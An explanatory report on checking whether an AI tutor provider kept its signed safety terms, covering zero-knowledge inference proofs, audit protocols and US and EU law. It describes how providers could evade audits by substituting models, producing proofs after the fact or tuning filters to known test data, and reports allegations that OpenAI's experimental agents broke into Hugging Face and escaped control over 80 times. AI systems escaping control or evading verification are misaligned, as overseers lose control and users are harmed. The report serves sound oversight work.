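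If the measured package had included the threshold and the refusal rule had been in force, the provider could not have raised the threshold unnoticed. The district's software would have stopped displaying replies on 10 April, and the student would not have seen the harmful one on 20 April. If the district had saved the attestations without checking them, it could still have shown in May that the program behind that reply was not the one named in the terms. To prove that the difference was a threshold of 0.95, an auditor would have to either obtain the new package or rebuild it with that threshold and compare the hashes.

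## Zero-knowledge proofs and audits against a committed model

A zero-knowledge proof would let the district confirm, on an ordinary computer and without relying on a chip maker, that a reply came from the model, prompt and filter versions the provider committed to in March. The provider could keep all three secret. Such a proof used to take hours for a reply from a large model, but in 2026 several groups cut this to a minute or two.

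### The statement that the provider proves

The provider starts by entering three commitments in the public log along with the terms:

*com*₁ = Commit(*W*; *ρ*₁), *com*₂ = Commit(*P*; *ρ*₂), *com*₃ = Commit(*F*; *ρ*₃)

Here *W* is the model's weights, *P* the system prompt and *F* the filter. When a student sends a request *x* and gets a reply *y*, the provider supplies a proof of the following statement:

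The provider knows values *W*, *P*, *F*, *ρ*₁, *ρ*₂ and *ρ*₃ that open the three commitments and for which

Model(*W*, *P*, *x*, *r*) = *y* and Score(*F*, *y*) < 0.80

The seed *r* determines which word the model picks when several are plausible. The district's software should help choose the seed, because otherwise the provider could try seeds until it got a reply it liked. The district knows *x*, *y*, *r*, the commitments and the threshold, and everything else stays secret.

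Luck and colleagues list three properties that such a proof system needs. *Completeness* means that an honest provider's proof of a true statement always passes the check. *Soundness* means that a dishonest provider has almost no chance of getting a false statement accepted. Luck and colleagues require a strong form of soundness, in which the provider must possess the secret values. *Zero knowledge* means that the district learns nothing from the proof except that the statement is true.

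The harmful reply scored 0.90, so it fails the second condition. Because the threshold of 0.80 is part of the statement being proved, the provider could not have produced a valid proof for that reply, whatever its settings file contained on 20 April.

The proof is reliable only if the commitments are correct. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a design for such proofs, warns that the server under suspicion must never supply the commitment used in the check. The district can take it from the log instead. If the model is secret, an auditor must also confirm once that *com*₁ contains tutor-0214.

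### Rounding errors and hidden prompts

Proof systems work with exact whole numbers, but AI chips mostly use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits. Because of rounding, a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With four digits, (1000 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 1000, because each step rounds back down, while 1000 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 1001.

A chip may add numbers in a different order when it handles more requests at once. This changes the results only slightly, but if two words are almost tied, it can change which one the model outputs, and then every later word may change too. An honest provider that reran its own model might get a different reply and be unable to prove that the model produced the first one.

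One solution is to convert the model to whole numbers and serve that version to users. Solberg did this with Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-32B. The converted model's first choice of next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions in a standard test text. Two newer models lost less than two percentage points on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic after conversion. A tutor could probably tolerate that loss, but the converted model behaves differently from the one on which the provider ran its safety tests. The terms should name the converted version as the snapshot, and the provider should repeat its safety tests on that version.

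The other solution is to keep floating-point numbers and accept any result within a set tolerance. This lets ordinary rounding errors through, but it also lets through small deliberate changes.

Hidden prompts cause a separate problem because the checker in Solberg's design needs the full sequence the model reads, which includes both the system prompt and the student's message. If the provider added a hidden prompt, the check would fail. The district's record contains only a hash of the prompt, so the provider would have to show the text to the district or an auditor.

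A zero-knowledge system can keep the prompt secret by treating it as *P* in the statement above. But *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that even a missing proof can leak information. If rounding sometimes prevents an honest provider from producing one, the pattern of failures gradually reveals something about the hidden calculation.

### Three systems that prove individual replies

On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype for proving that a reply came from a given model without revealing the model's weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests uses including consumer products, internal security and checking whether companies comply with limits on the pace of AI development. Most of the measurements come from Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for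 MoE models*, but the time for a single request comes from *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a different method. Sable followed later in November, as did FlashProve-Next, which is the work of an independent researcher rather than Anthropic.

| | FlashProve | Sable | FlashProve-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion | Qwen3-0.6B, 0.6 billion |
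| Time to prove | 58.8 s after a 1,024-token prompt | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 450.2 s |
| Time to check | 17 to 21 s | 19 s | 0.01 s |
| Proof size (1 MiB ≈ 1.05 MB) | 18.8 MB | 134.8 MiB | 8 MiB |
| Hides the weights? | Yes | No | Intended, but not yet proved for this version |
| Main gap | Covers one token by default | Checker must see the whole prompt | Checks only samples of the calculation |

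FlashProve handles by far the largest model. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for Llama 4 Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve can process about 110 tokens a second on one chip when it proves many requests together, but this still takes 72 to 94 times as much computation as running the model normally.

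The title of Constantin's article overstates what FlashProve does by default. Solberg, who has a competing system, writes that a standard FlashProve proof covers only one token, the one the model rates most likely to come next. *Maverick* describes it the same way. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but less strictly. Anthropic called the work "intermediate progress". It also checked its mathematical arguments for the protocol by computer, but according to Pogorelec it does not promise that the paper, the checked protocol and the running code match.

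The provider needs about 39 minutes to create a FlashProve commitment, which then lasts for about 16 million requests. A tutor sending 50,000 replies a day would use it up in 320 days. The next commitment would look different even if the weights were the same, so an auditor would have to confirm that the provider had not also changed the model.

Sable covers the whole reply, including the random choices and the point at which the model stopped. Without a check on stopping, a provider could cut off a reply just before the line telling a distressed student whom to call, and the shortened reply would still pass. Proving a 4,096-token reply costs 6.4 cents and takes 41 to 50 times as much computing time as generating it. If all 50,000 daily replies were that long, the provider would spend about $3,200 a day and keep 54 GPUs busy around the clock.

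A tutor with a secret model could not use Sable, because each proof reveals a small part of the encoded weights. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs are enough to reconstruct all of them. Someone who collected every proof from the tutor would have the model in about nine hours. Solberg therefore recommends the current version only for open models and for auditors who can handle its large proofs.

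FlashProve-Next comes closest to what a commercial service would want, because it keeps ordinary floating-point numbers and covers hidden prompts and hidden reasoning. It does this by checking randomly chosen pieces of each calculation. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the work, or replace just under half of the words, and still pass every time. Lowering that limit to a tenth would take about 6.6 times the computing resources per proof. The prototype is also slow, taking nearly five times as long as Sable to produce a proof for a model about a fiftieth the size.

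None of these measurements includes a content filter. Song excludes outside classifiers unless the provider commits to them separately. In the district's case, the promised model probably did write the harmful reply, so a proof covering only the model would pass, and the district would learn nothing about the threshold.

Proving only the filter's part would make more sense. The district already has the reply, so the provider would need to prove only that Score(*F*, *y*) < 0.80. Many filters are also much smaller than the models they check. Based on Sable's figures, a proof for a filter with 8 billion parameters would probably take roughly 23 seconds for 4,096 tokens, if proving time grows in proportion to model size. The provider would still need a proof that hides the filter.

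The December findings also affect the choice of cryptography. FlashProve and Sable rely on hash functions, while the older system zkLLM uses elliptic curves. The suspected weaknesses are in curves that zkLLM doesn't use, but a contract meant to last for years should avoid all elliptic curves until more is known.

### Committing to every reply and auditing a few

A provider does not have to prove every reply if it cannot predict which ones an auditor will ask about. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, turn this into a procedure:

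1. The provider publishes a commitment to a high-precision version of its model.
2. For every reply, it records the model's scores for the possible next tokens and sends the user a commitment to them.
3. An auditor sends requests that look like any other user's, and asks for a proof only after the reply has arrived.
4. The provider proves how far its recorded scores are from those of the high-precision model.

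Rounding alone rarely causes large differences in the scores. When Guo and colleagues tested the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the scores were clearly off for 0.017% of tokens in honest use, 1.7% when they used 8-bit numbers, and 11% when they substituted a smaller model.

Keeping these records slowed the service by only 0.3% to 1.0%, but an audited request took 400 to 900 times as long as an ordinary one. The prototype also created its evidence inside a processor's TEE, so anyone using it would again have to trust a chip maker. Guo and colleagues say a zero-knowledge proof could replace the TEE, with substantially more overhead.

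They calculate how many audits would catch a provider that cheats on a tenth of its requests, assuming the test recognises only 1% of the affected replies:

1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.01)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

So 3,000 audits give a 95% chance of at least one alarm. But Guo and colleagues would ignore up to three alarms a day to protect honest providers. Waiting for a fourth lowers the chance of catching a cheating provider to about 35% on any one day, although a provider that cheated for a month would almost certainly be caught.

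Running 3,000 audits would take the tutor as much time as 1.2 to 2.7 million ordinary replies, or 24 to 54 times its daily output. The same number of audits would be negligible extra work for a service that handles billions of requests a day.

The method also assumes that the provider wants to save money and therefore cheats often. But raising a threshold saves no computing time and affects very few replies. At the earlier rate of one in 5,000, 3,000 random audits would have a 55% chance of missing every affected reply.

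The provider must make its commitment before the checker requests an audit. In SVIP, an earlier scheme, the checker asks for evidence after receiving the reply, so a provider can send the checker's question to the promised model and serve everyone else from a cheaper one. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (Liu, 2026) instead proposes that the provider commit to a summary of the model's internal activity along with each reply. In tests on models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, this method exposed all 17 attempted substitutions, all of which had passed a check like SVIP's. It added at most 2.1% to the computing time when the service handled 32 requests together.

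Liu's commitment does not prove that the summary came from the model that wrote the reply. A provider could reply with a substitute model and run the promised one in the background to obtain a convincing summary. Doing so took 97% as long as serving everyone honestly, so a provider trying to save money would gain very little. A provider that preferred the substitute for another reason, perhaps because it refused fewer questions, might still do it.

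The district does not need random audits for its dispute because it knows which reply to ask about. Its terms could require the provider to commit to the filter's score with each reply and prove the score on request within ten working days. The provider would then need to generate proofs only when somebody complained. If the district asked about the reply of 20 April, the provider could not prove a score below 0.80. It might blame a technical fault, so the terms should state what happens if no proof arrives.

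As with receipts, an even cheaper option is to let an auditor run the committed filter on the transcript without a zero-knowledge proof. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that rerunning a model on a finished reply costs about 1% as much as generating it, because the checker can process all the words at once. For a single school contract, this is the better choice. Proofs become worthwhile when the provider will not show its system to any outsider, or when thousands of customers want to check for themselves.

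### Proofs made after the fact

A valid proof does not establish which machine served the student, because the provider can produce a trace (the record of a calculation's intermediate results) later on another computer. Song describes the claim as being about "possession of a compliant trace, not about which GPU executed what".

Suppose the provider had turned the filter off on 10 April. In May it could take any harmless reply from that period, run the committed filter on it, get a score of 0.10 and produce a valid proof. Only replies scoring 0.80 or more would lack proofs. If the district asked for proofs for 100 randomly chosen replies, it would probably find nothing wrong.

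The district could prevent this by refusing to display a reply until the proof arrived, but students wouldn't wait a minute for each answer. Hardware attestation is much faster, so it is better suited to blocking replies in real time, while proofs are more useful for settling a dispute afterwards.

Regulators face the same limitation. Constantin reports that they might use FlashProve to check that a company's chips are serving approved models. Proofs for individual replies would not show what else the chips were doing, so regulators would also need a reliable account of the chips' total workload.

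### Testing a committed filter on fresh examples

A proof that the filter ran correctly, like an attestation, does not show that the filter works well. An auditor has to test the filter to find out how often it misses harmful replies. The provider can also prove the test results, for example that the filter in *com*₃ blocked 970 of 1,000 harmful replies.

Such results can be badly misleading if the provider knew the test data in advance. In a July 2026 attack by Luck and colleagues, a model scored over 99% accuracy in the audit but under 30% on fresh data. Six of the nine published certification methods they reviewed were at least partly vulnerable. A commitment does not solve this problem, because the provider can deploy exactly the model that passed the audit.

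Their remedy is to use test data that are independent of both the model and its training data. For the tutor, this means that the provider should commit to the finished filter before the auditor chooses any examples, and the auditor should take them from a source the provider can't see or predict. Standard statistics then limit how misleading the result can be. If *n* is the number of examples and *ε* the size of the error,

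P(audit result is off by *ε* or more) ≤ 2*e*^(−2*nε*²)

With 1,000 examples, the audit has at most a 1.4% chance of being wrong by five percentage points or more. A gap of 70 points, like the one Luck and colleagues produced, would be practically impossible.

Once the provider has seen many of the auditor's examples, it can prepare the next version of the filter to pass them, and Luck and colleagues consider it unlikely that an audit reusing those examples can be secure. The auditor therefore needs new examples for every update, which it could write during the 30-day notice period.

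The examples must also resemble what the tutor writes to students. If the auditor drew them all from history lessons, the filter could do well on the test and still miss a harmful reply about self-harm.

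## What courts and regulators can do with signed terms

By June the district might have the signed terms, a timestamp token, a log containing no notice, and an auditor's finding that the harmful reply scored 0.90. If the provider still refuses to settle, a court must decide whether it can consider these records, whether the March terms bound the provider, and what the district gets if the provider broke them. Cryptography helps most with getting the records admitted, which is rarely the hardest part of a case.

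### Admitting electronic records in US courts

Anyone who offers a document in a US federal court has to show that it is what they say it is. For electronic records, this used to require a witness. Since December 2017, two additions to the Federal Rules of Evidence have allowed a written certification instead, as Joseph explains in *Self-Authentication of Electronic Evidence*. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic process "that produces an accurate result". Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, which people usually authenticate by comparing hashes.

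The district's technician could certify under Rule 902(14) that the copy of the terms has the same hash as the March file, and under Rule 902(13) that standard software accepted the signature and the log receipt. According to Joseph, the technician has to describe their qualifications, the steps they took and what they would say as a witness. The district must also give the provider written notice, the records and the certification in advance. Joseph advises allowing plenty of time, because a challenge may require an expert.

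The judge then decides only whether a reasonable juror could find the records authentic, and the jury decides whether they are. Authentic records can still be inadmissible, most often because of the hearsay rule, which generally excludes out-of-court statements offered to prove what they assert. The rule would not exclude the March terms or a receipt from the provider showing a score of 0.90, because a party's own statements are admissible against that party. If the provider offered its own logs to prove that the filter ran at 0.80, it would probably need the exception for regularly kept business records, which a judge can refuse if the records look untrustworthy.

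Terms don't need a digital signature to be admitted as evidence. A court would probably admit an ordinary email from the provider with the terms attached, and Joseph says a witness can authenticate a web page by testifying that the printout matches what they saw. A signature helps later, if the provider tells the jury that somebody altered the attachment. State courts have their own rules of evidence, many of them similar, and arbitrators usually have more freedom in deciding what to admit.

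### Presumptions in EU law

EU law makes some electronic records harder to challenge. Under *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014), known as eIDAS, a court may not reject an electronic seal merely because it is electronic. If the seal is "qualified", the court also presumes that the data are intact and came from the organisation named in the seal. For a qualified timestamp, it presumes that the date and time are accurate and the data unchanged. The regulation has since changed, but Better Regulation's *Article 35 Legal effects of electronic seals* (2024) shows that the presumption for qualified seals remains in the version in force since May 2024.

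A qualified seal or timestamp must come from a supplier that a national authority has approved and supervises, so the presumption would not cover an ordinary RFC 3161 token. The extra cost would probably be worth it for the district, which would otherwise have to prove that an ordinary signature is genuine. With a qualified seal, a provider that blamed a stolen key would have to produce evidence of the theft.

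The presumptions would not help a court discover a second version of the terms. If the provider timestamped two versions on the same morning, the court would presume that both dates were correct. The 2024 changes to eIDAS added a presumption that the entries in a "qualified electronic ledger" are intact and in the right order, which would help if the operator of a transparency log obtained that status. None of these presumptions establishes that the contents are true.

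### Contracts, online terms and published policies

Whether an authentic promise binds the provider depends mostly on the kind of document that contains it:

| Promise | Can the provider change it alone? | Can a customer enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiated contract | Only as the contract allows | Yes |
| Online terms with a change clause | Often, with proper notice | Yes, until a valid change takes effect |
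| Published policy | Yes | Rarely, unless a contract includes it |
| Voluntary pledge | Yes | Almost never |

The district's negotiated contract lets the provider change the filter on 30 days' written notice, so a change made without notice does not alter the terms. The promise to block replies scoring 0.80 or more was therefore still in force on 20 April, whatever the settings file contained.

Customers who click "I agree" are in a weaker position, but a provider can't always bind them by editing a web page. In *Douglas v. U.S. District Court* (2007), a telephone company posted new terms on its website, including extra charges and an arbitration clause. A customer kept using the service for four years without learning of the new terms. A federal appeals court held that they did not bind him, because customers have no duty to keep checking a website for changes.

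The result may differ if the provider emails its customers. Many US courts treat continued use after clear notice as acceptance, so a tutor's individual subscribers could be bound by a threshold of 0.95 without having read it. Some courts have refused to enforce terms that a company may rewrite at any time, including retroactively, reasoning that such a company has promised nothing. In the EU, a clause that lets a business change a contract without a valid reason stated in the contract may be unfair to consumers. That rule does not protect a school district, which is not a consumer.

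A public log would help these customers more than it would help the district, because they probably didn't save a copy of the terms. The log would show which version was online when they subscribed.

A published safety policy usually states what the company intends to do. If the company also calls it voluntary, as Anthropic does with its scaling policy, a customer would find it hard to argue that it was part of a contract. But a customer with enough bargaining power can make a policy part of the contract by including its name and hash. Without the hash, the clause might apply to any later version the provider writes.

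### A "morally binding" commitment

At the end of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give their oversight staff enough authority, accept outside assessments, and have a board-level committee at each company review reports on its controls.

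President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and nobody announced a way to enforce it. Proof that the companies made the promise would therefore be of little use to someone suing over it. Signing the text with ML-DSA and entering it in three logs would not have created a legal duty, because the companies had not agreed to owe one to anybody. Contract law also generally requires something in exchange for a promise. Courts sometimes enforce a promise without an exchange if a person reasonably relied on it and lost out, but few people could show they relied on a general pledge about internal controls.

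An authentic public copy would still settle smaller questions. Duball quotes the commitment to ensure that models do not hack or access systems "in intended ways", presumably a slip for "unintended". A reader of the article cannot tell who made the slip.

A voluntary pledge is most likely to get a company into legal trouble under the law against deceptive business practices, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. If one of the six companies told customers that outside auditors had checked its controls when they had not, that false statement could be illegal even though the pledge itself was unenforceable. Duball notes that Trump did not mention the FTC when he said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with bad actors.

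### Damages for a broken contract

Contract damages are meant to put the customer where it would have been if the provider had kept its promise. The district would have to prove a loss that the provider could have foreseen when it signed. It might recover the cost of a replacement tutor or part of its fees, but many software contracts cap liability at the amount the customer paid over a year.

The harmful reply's score matters as much as the threshold. If the reply scored 0.90, the change of threshold caused its delivery. If it scored 0.60, the district could still complain about the missing notice, but could hardly blame the lack of notice for what the student read.

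The provider might also argue that the same change would have been lawful with notice, so the district lost only the notice. The district would answer that it would have used the 30 days to prevent the harm. An email from March saying that the 0.80 threshold was a condition of the purchase would help prove this.

To avoid such arguments, the contract can fix a sum in advance. At $1,000 for each day of an unannounced change, the provider would owe $11,000 for 10 to 20 April. Courts usually enforce such clauses if the sum was a reasonable estimate of the loss and not a punishment. A right to end the contract and get the unused fees back may be worth more to a school.

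### Deceptive statements about safety

Under the FTC Act, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Vague boasts are not usually deceptive under this test, and "industry-leading safeguards" is probably too general to be false. But "we block every reply scoring 0.80 or more" becomes false as soon as the provider raises the threshold. If the provider leaves that sentence on its website, a log and a timestamp can establish how long the false statement stayed up.

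In 2004 the FTC also brought a case over changed terms, against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading course. The company had promised not to rent out customers' personal information, then changed its privacy policy to allow this and applied the change to information it already held. Gateway settled. The case concerned privacy, but the same reasoning could apply to a provider that quietly weakened a safety feature people had already paid for.

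Customers cannot sue under the FTC Act. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can seek an order and then penalties if the company breaks it. State law is often stronger. California's unfair competition law, for example, allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation in cases brought by the state.

State attorneys general have begun to use these laws against OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, claiming that the company had deceived users about ChatGPT's dangers, according to Action News Jax. In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). That ruling did not decide whether OpenAI had deceived anyone.

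Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. Their main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety, according to Bernard and Hendrix's summary in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). Among other evidence, the states cite the age rating of OpenAI's app and an unfulfilled pledge to devote a larger share of its computing power to safety research. Nobody could have sued OpenAI just for breaking that pledge, but the states are now using it to argue that the company's image of safety was false.

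California followed in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns a July cyberattack in which OpenAI's experimental agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state alleges that OpenAI had assured the public it tested such models in secure environments under constant oversight, but had failed to follow its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with published material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, while admitting that it had lost control of agents over 80 times during testing. If this account of the subpoenas is accurate, even a state that can legally demand records may have trouble getting them, and the district would have fewer powers.

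### AI safety laws in California, New York and the EU

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on the most powerful AI models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
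|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Main disclosures | Public safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | Public safety framework | Full framework and model reports to the EU's AI Office, with public summaries where needed |
| Changes to the framework | Public within 30 days, with reasons | Developer publishes the revised text | To the AI Office within five business days |
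| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires some AI developers to write a framework covering ten subjects, such as how they decide whether a model is dangerous and how they protect its weights. The requirement applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must then follow the framework they wrote, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if they don't.

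Unlike the district's notice clause, SB 53 lets a developer amend its framework first and publish the new text up to 30 days later. Someone investigating an incident in between might not know which text applied. The law requires developers to keep the unredacted versions of redacted documents for five years, but it does not require them to sign or timestamp anything or to keep old frameworks online. The official file of the law carries a dated attestation that nobody has altered it since its release.

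SB 53 also prohibits "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, how the developer manages it, or whether the developer is following its framework. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. If a company wrote that outside testers had examined a model when they had not, the attorney general would have to consider what the company knew at the time. Timestamped internal reports could help either side show this.

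An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that, while considering the bill, legislators added this exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. New York's act also prohibits false statements, and the EU's AI Act lets the Commission fine a developer for giving it incorrect or misleading information.

SB 53 had its first public test in February 2026, when the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards OpenAI's framework seemed to require. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the law sets a low bar because a company need only "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it". The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. OpenAI's claim that the wording was ambiguous could matter in such a case, because the good-faith exception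 covers statements about compliance but not a failure to comply.

SB 53 is also narrow. It defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A loss of control counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, and that the law's author, Senator Scott Wiener, considers this gap a mistake. In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The caption of California's November complaint cites the unfair competition and public nuisance laws instead of SB 53.

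### Anthropic's two frameworks

SB 53 penalises developers for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less. Gallagher accuses Anthropic of doing this with its Frontier Compliance Framework, the thinner companion to its voluntary scaling policy. She argues that an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance because the company designed the framework to be easy to follow.

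When Anthropic published its compliance framework in December 2025, it said the framework would meet California's requirements and those of other regulators. It said its scaling policy would remain its voluntary view of best practice, even where that went beyond the law or differed from it.

This reasonably explains why there are two documents, but it does not address Gallagher's complaint that the detailed promises are in the one nobody can enforce. The law is partly to blame, because a company that put all its ambitions into the binding document would risk a penalty whenever it fell short, while a competitor with a vague framework would not. Gallagher wants independent bodies to write minimum standards, as they do for company accounts. She cites Dean Ball, who thinks the law's lack of detailed rules may be a strength because the technology is changing fast. But a minimum standard could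 require specific commitments without prescribing technical methods.

The ban on false statements covers anything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk, wherever it says it, so California could act if Anthropic falsely claimed to have applied a protection from its scaling policy. The statutory definition of a framework, "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks, also seems broad enough to include the scaling policy. The attorney general could argue that Anthropic must comply with both its framework and its scaling policy, though a court might well reject that.

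### Dated safeguards in Raine v. OpenAI

*Raine v. OpenAI* is the lawsuit that most resembles the district's dispute. Adam Raine's parents brought it after he died by suicide at age 16 on 11 April 2025. The *First Amended Complaint*, written by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that OpenAI weakened ChatGPT's safeguards on two dates.

The complaint relies on public documents. OpenAI's July 2022 guidelines required the model to refuse requests for several kinds of content, including self-harm. On 8 May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced them with its Model Spec, a description of how its models should behave. Under it, the model should give users in distress "a space" to feel heard, point them to support, and not "change or quit the conversation". A revision of 12 February 2025 put self-harm in a section on taking extra care in risky situations and left it off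 the list of disallowed content.

Edelson PC says this removed a rule against any discussion of suicide. The quoted guidelines are narrower, since they define self-harm content as material that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" such acts. The complaint also acknowledges that the February text told the model not to encourage or enable self-harm, and elsewhere says the Model Spec required the model to refuse self-harm requests. A court would need the full text of each version to judge how much changed.

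Even the full texts would establish only how OpenAI wanted its models to behave, not which snapshot, system prompt or filter was in use when Raine wrote on a particular night. According to the complaint, OpenAI's systems tracked the pattern in his messages, so the company may have much better evidence than the published documents.

Besides changes of wording, the complaint alleges that GPT-4o had a perfect score on self-harm instructions when OpenAI tested it with single questions, but scored 73.5% in longer conversations. If that comparison is fair, the safeguard could have been in force on every relevant date and still have failed.

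OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death and says the chatbot told Raine more than 100 times to seek help (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, July 2026) reported that related lawsuits in California could soon double to 50 or more and that the litigation might last for years.

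### When the record is missing

In US federal courts, a company that expects a lawsuit has to take reasonable steps to keep relevant electronic records. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can order measures to repair the harm if the company loses records that nobody can replace. Before telling the jury to presume that the missing records were unfavourable to the company, the judge must first find that the company intended to deprive the other side of them.

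If the provider's server routinely deleted the entry for 20 April before the district complained, the provider could say it had no reason to expect a lawsuit. Deleting records after being asked to keep them would look much worse, so the district should write to the provider as soon as it learns of the incident and ask it to keep the logs, settings files, model snapshot and random values for its commitments.

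The contract requires the provider to keep records for 12 months, so deleting them early would be a breach. But a contractual duty to keep records does not automatically count as a duty to keep them for a lawsuit, so a judge might still refuse to presume anything about what the deleted records contained. The terms can address this by stating that if the provider cannot produce the record of a reply, an arbitrator will assume that the filter was not running as promised. They could also let the provider rebut that assumption, for example by showing that a fire had destroyed the server.

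The EU is adding a similar presumption to its product liability law. For products, including software, placed on the market after 9 December 2026, courts must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to. This helps injured people, such as a student, but not an organisation with a contract claim.

### The district's claim

The district's best claim is for breach of contract. SB 53 would not help, because harm to one student falls far short of its definition of catastrophic risk and only the attorney general can seek penalties. The district could report the provider to the FTC or the state for deceptive statements, but it could not make either act.

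In a civil case the district only has to show that its account is more likely than not to be true. This standard is much lower than the one proofs in a cryptography paper aim for, and it lets the court combine pieces of evidence that would each be inconclusive alone. The promised filter scores the harmful reply 0.90, it stopped blocking most of the auditor's test conversations between 6 and 13 April, and the log contains no notice. The provider could offer an innocent explanation for any one of these facts, but it would struggle to explain them all without admitting a breach.

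A lawsuit would also give the district access to evidence that isn't in any receipt or log. The district could demand the settings files for April and the engineers' messages about them, and could question whoever changed the filter under oath. If the provider handed over the March file and claimed it was still in use on 20 April, the file would match the commitment, but the engineer who typed 0.95 would have to lie under oath to support the claim.

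If the evidence shows that the provider raised the threshold, the district has proved that the provider breached the terms twice, by giving no notice and by delivering a reply that the filter should have blocked. The district would probably get out of the contract with a partial refund and any agreed damages, which might come to less than its legal fees. If the threshold never changed and the filter crashed, delivering the reply was still a breach, because the terms require the provider to block such replies and list no exceptions.

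The student's family did not sign the terms, so they normally could not sue the provider for breaking them. They might sue for negligence instead, and the signed terms would be useful evidence that the provider had considered a 0.80 threshold appropriate for children.
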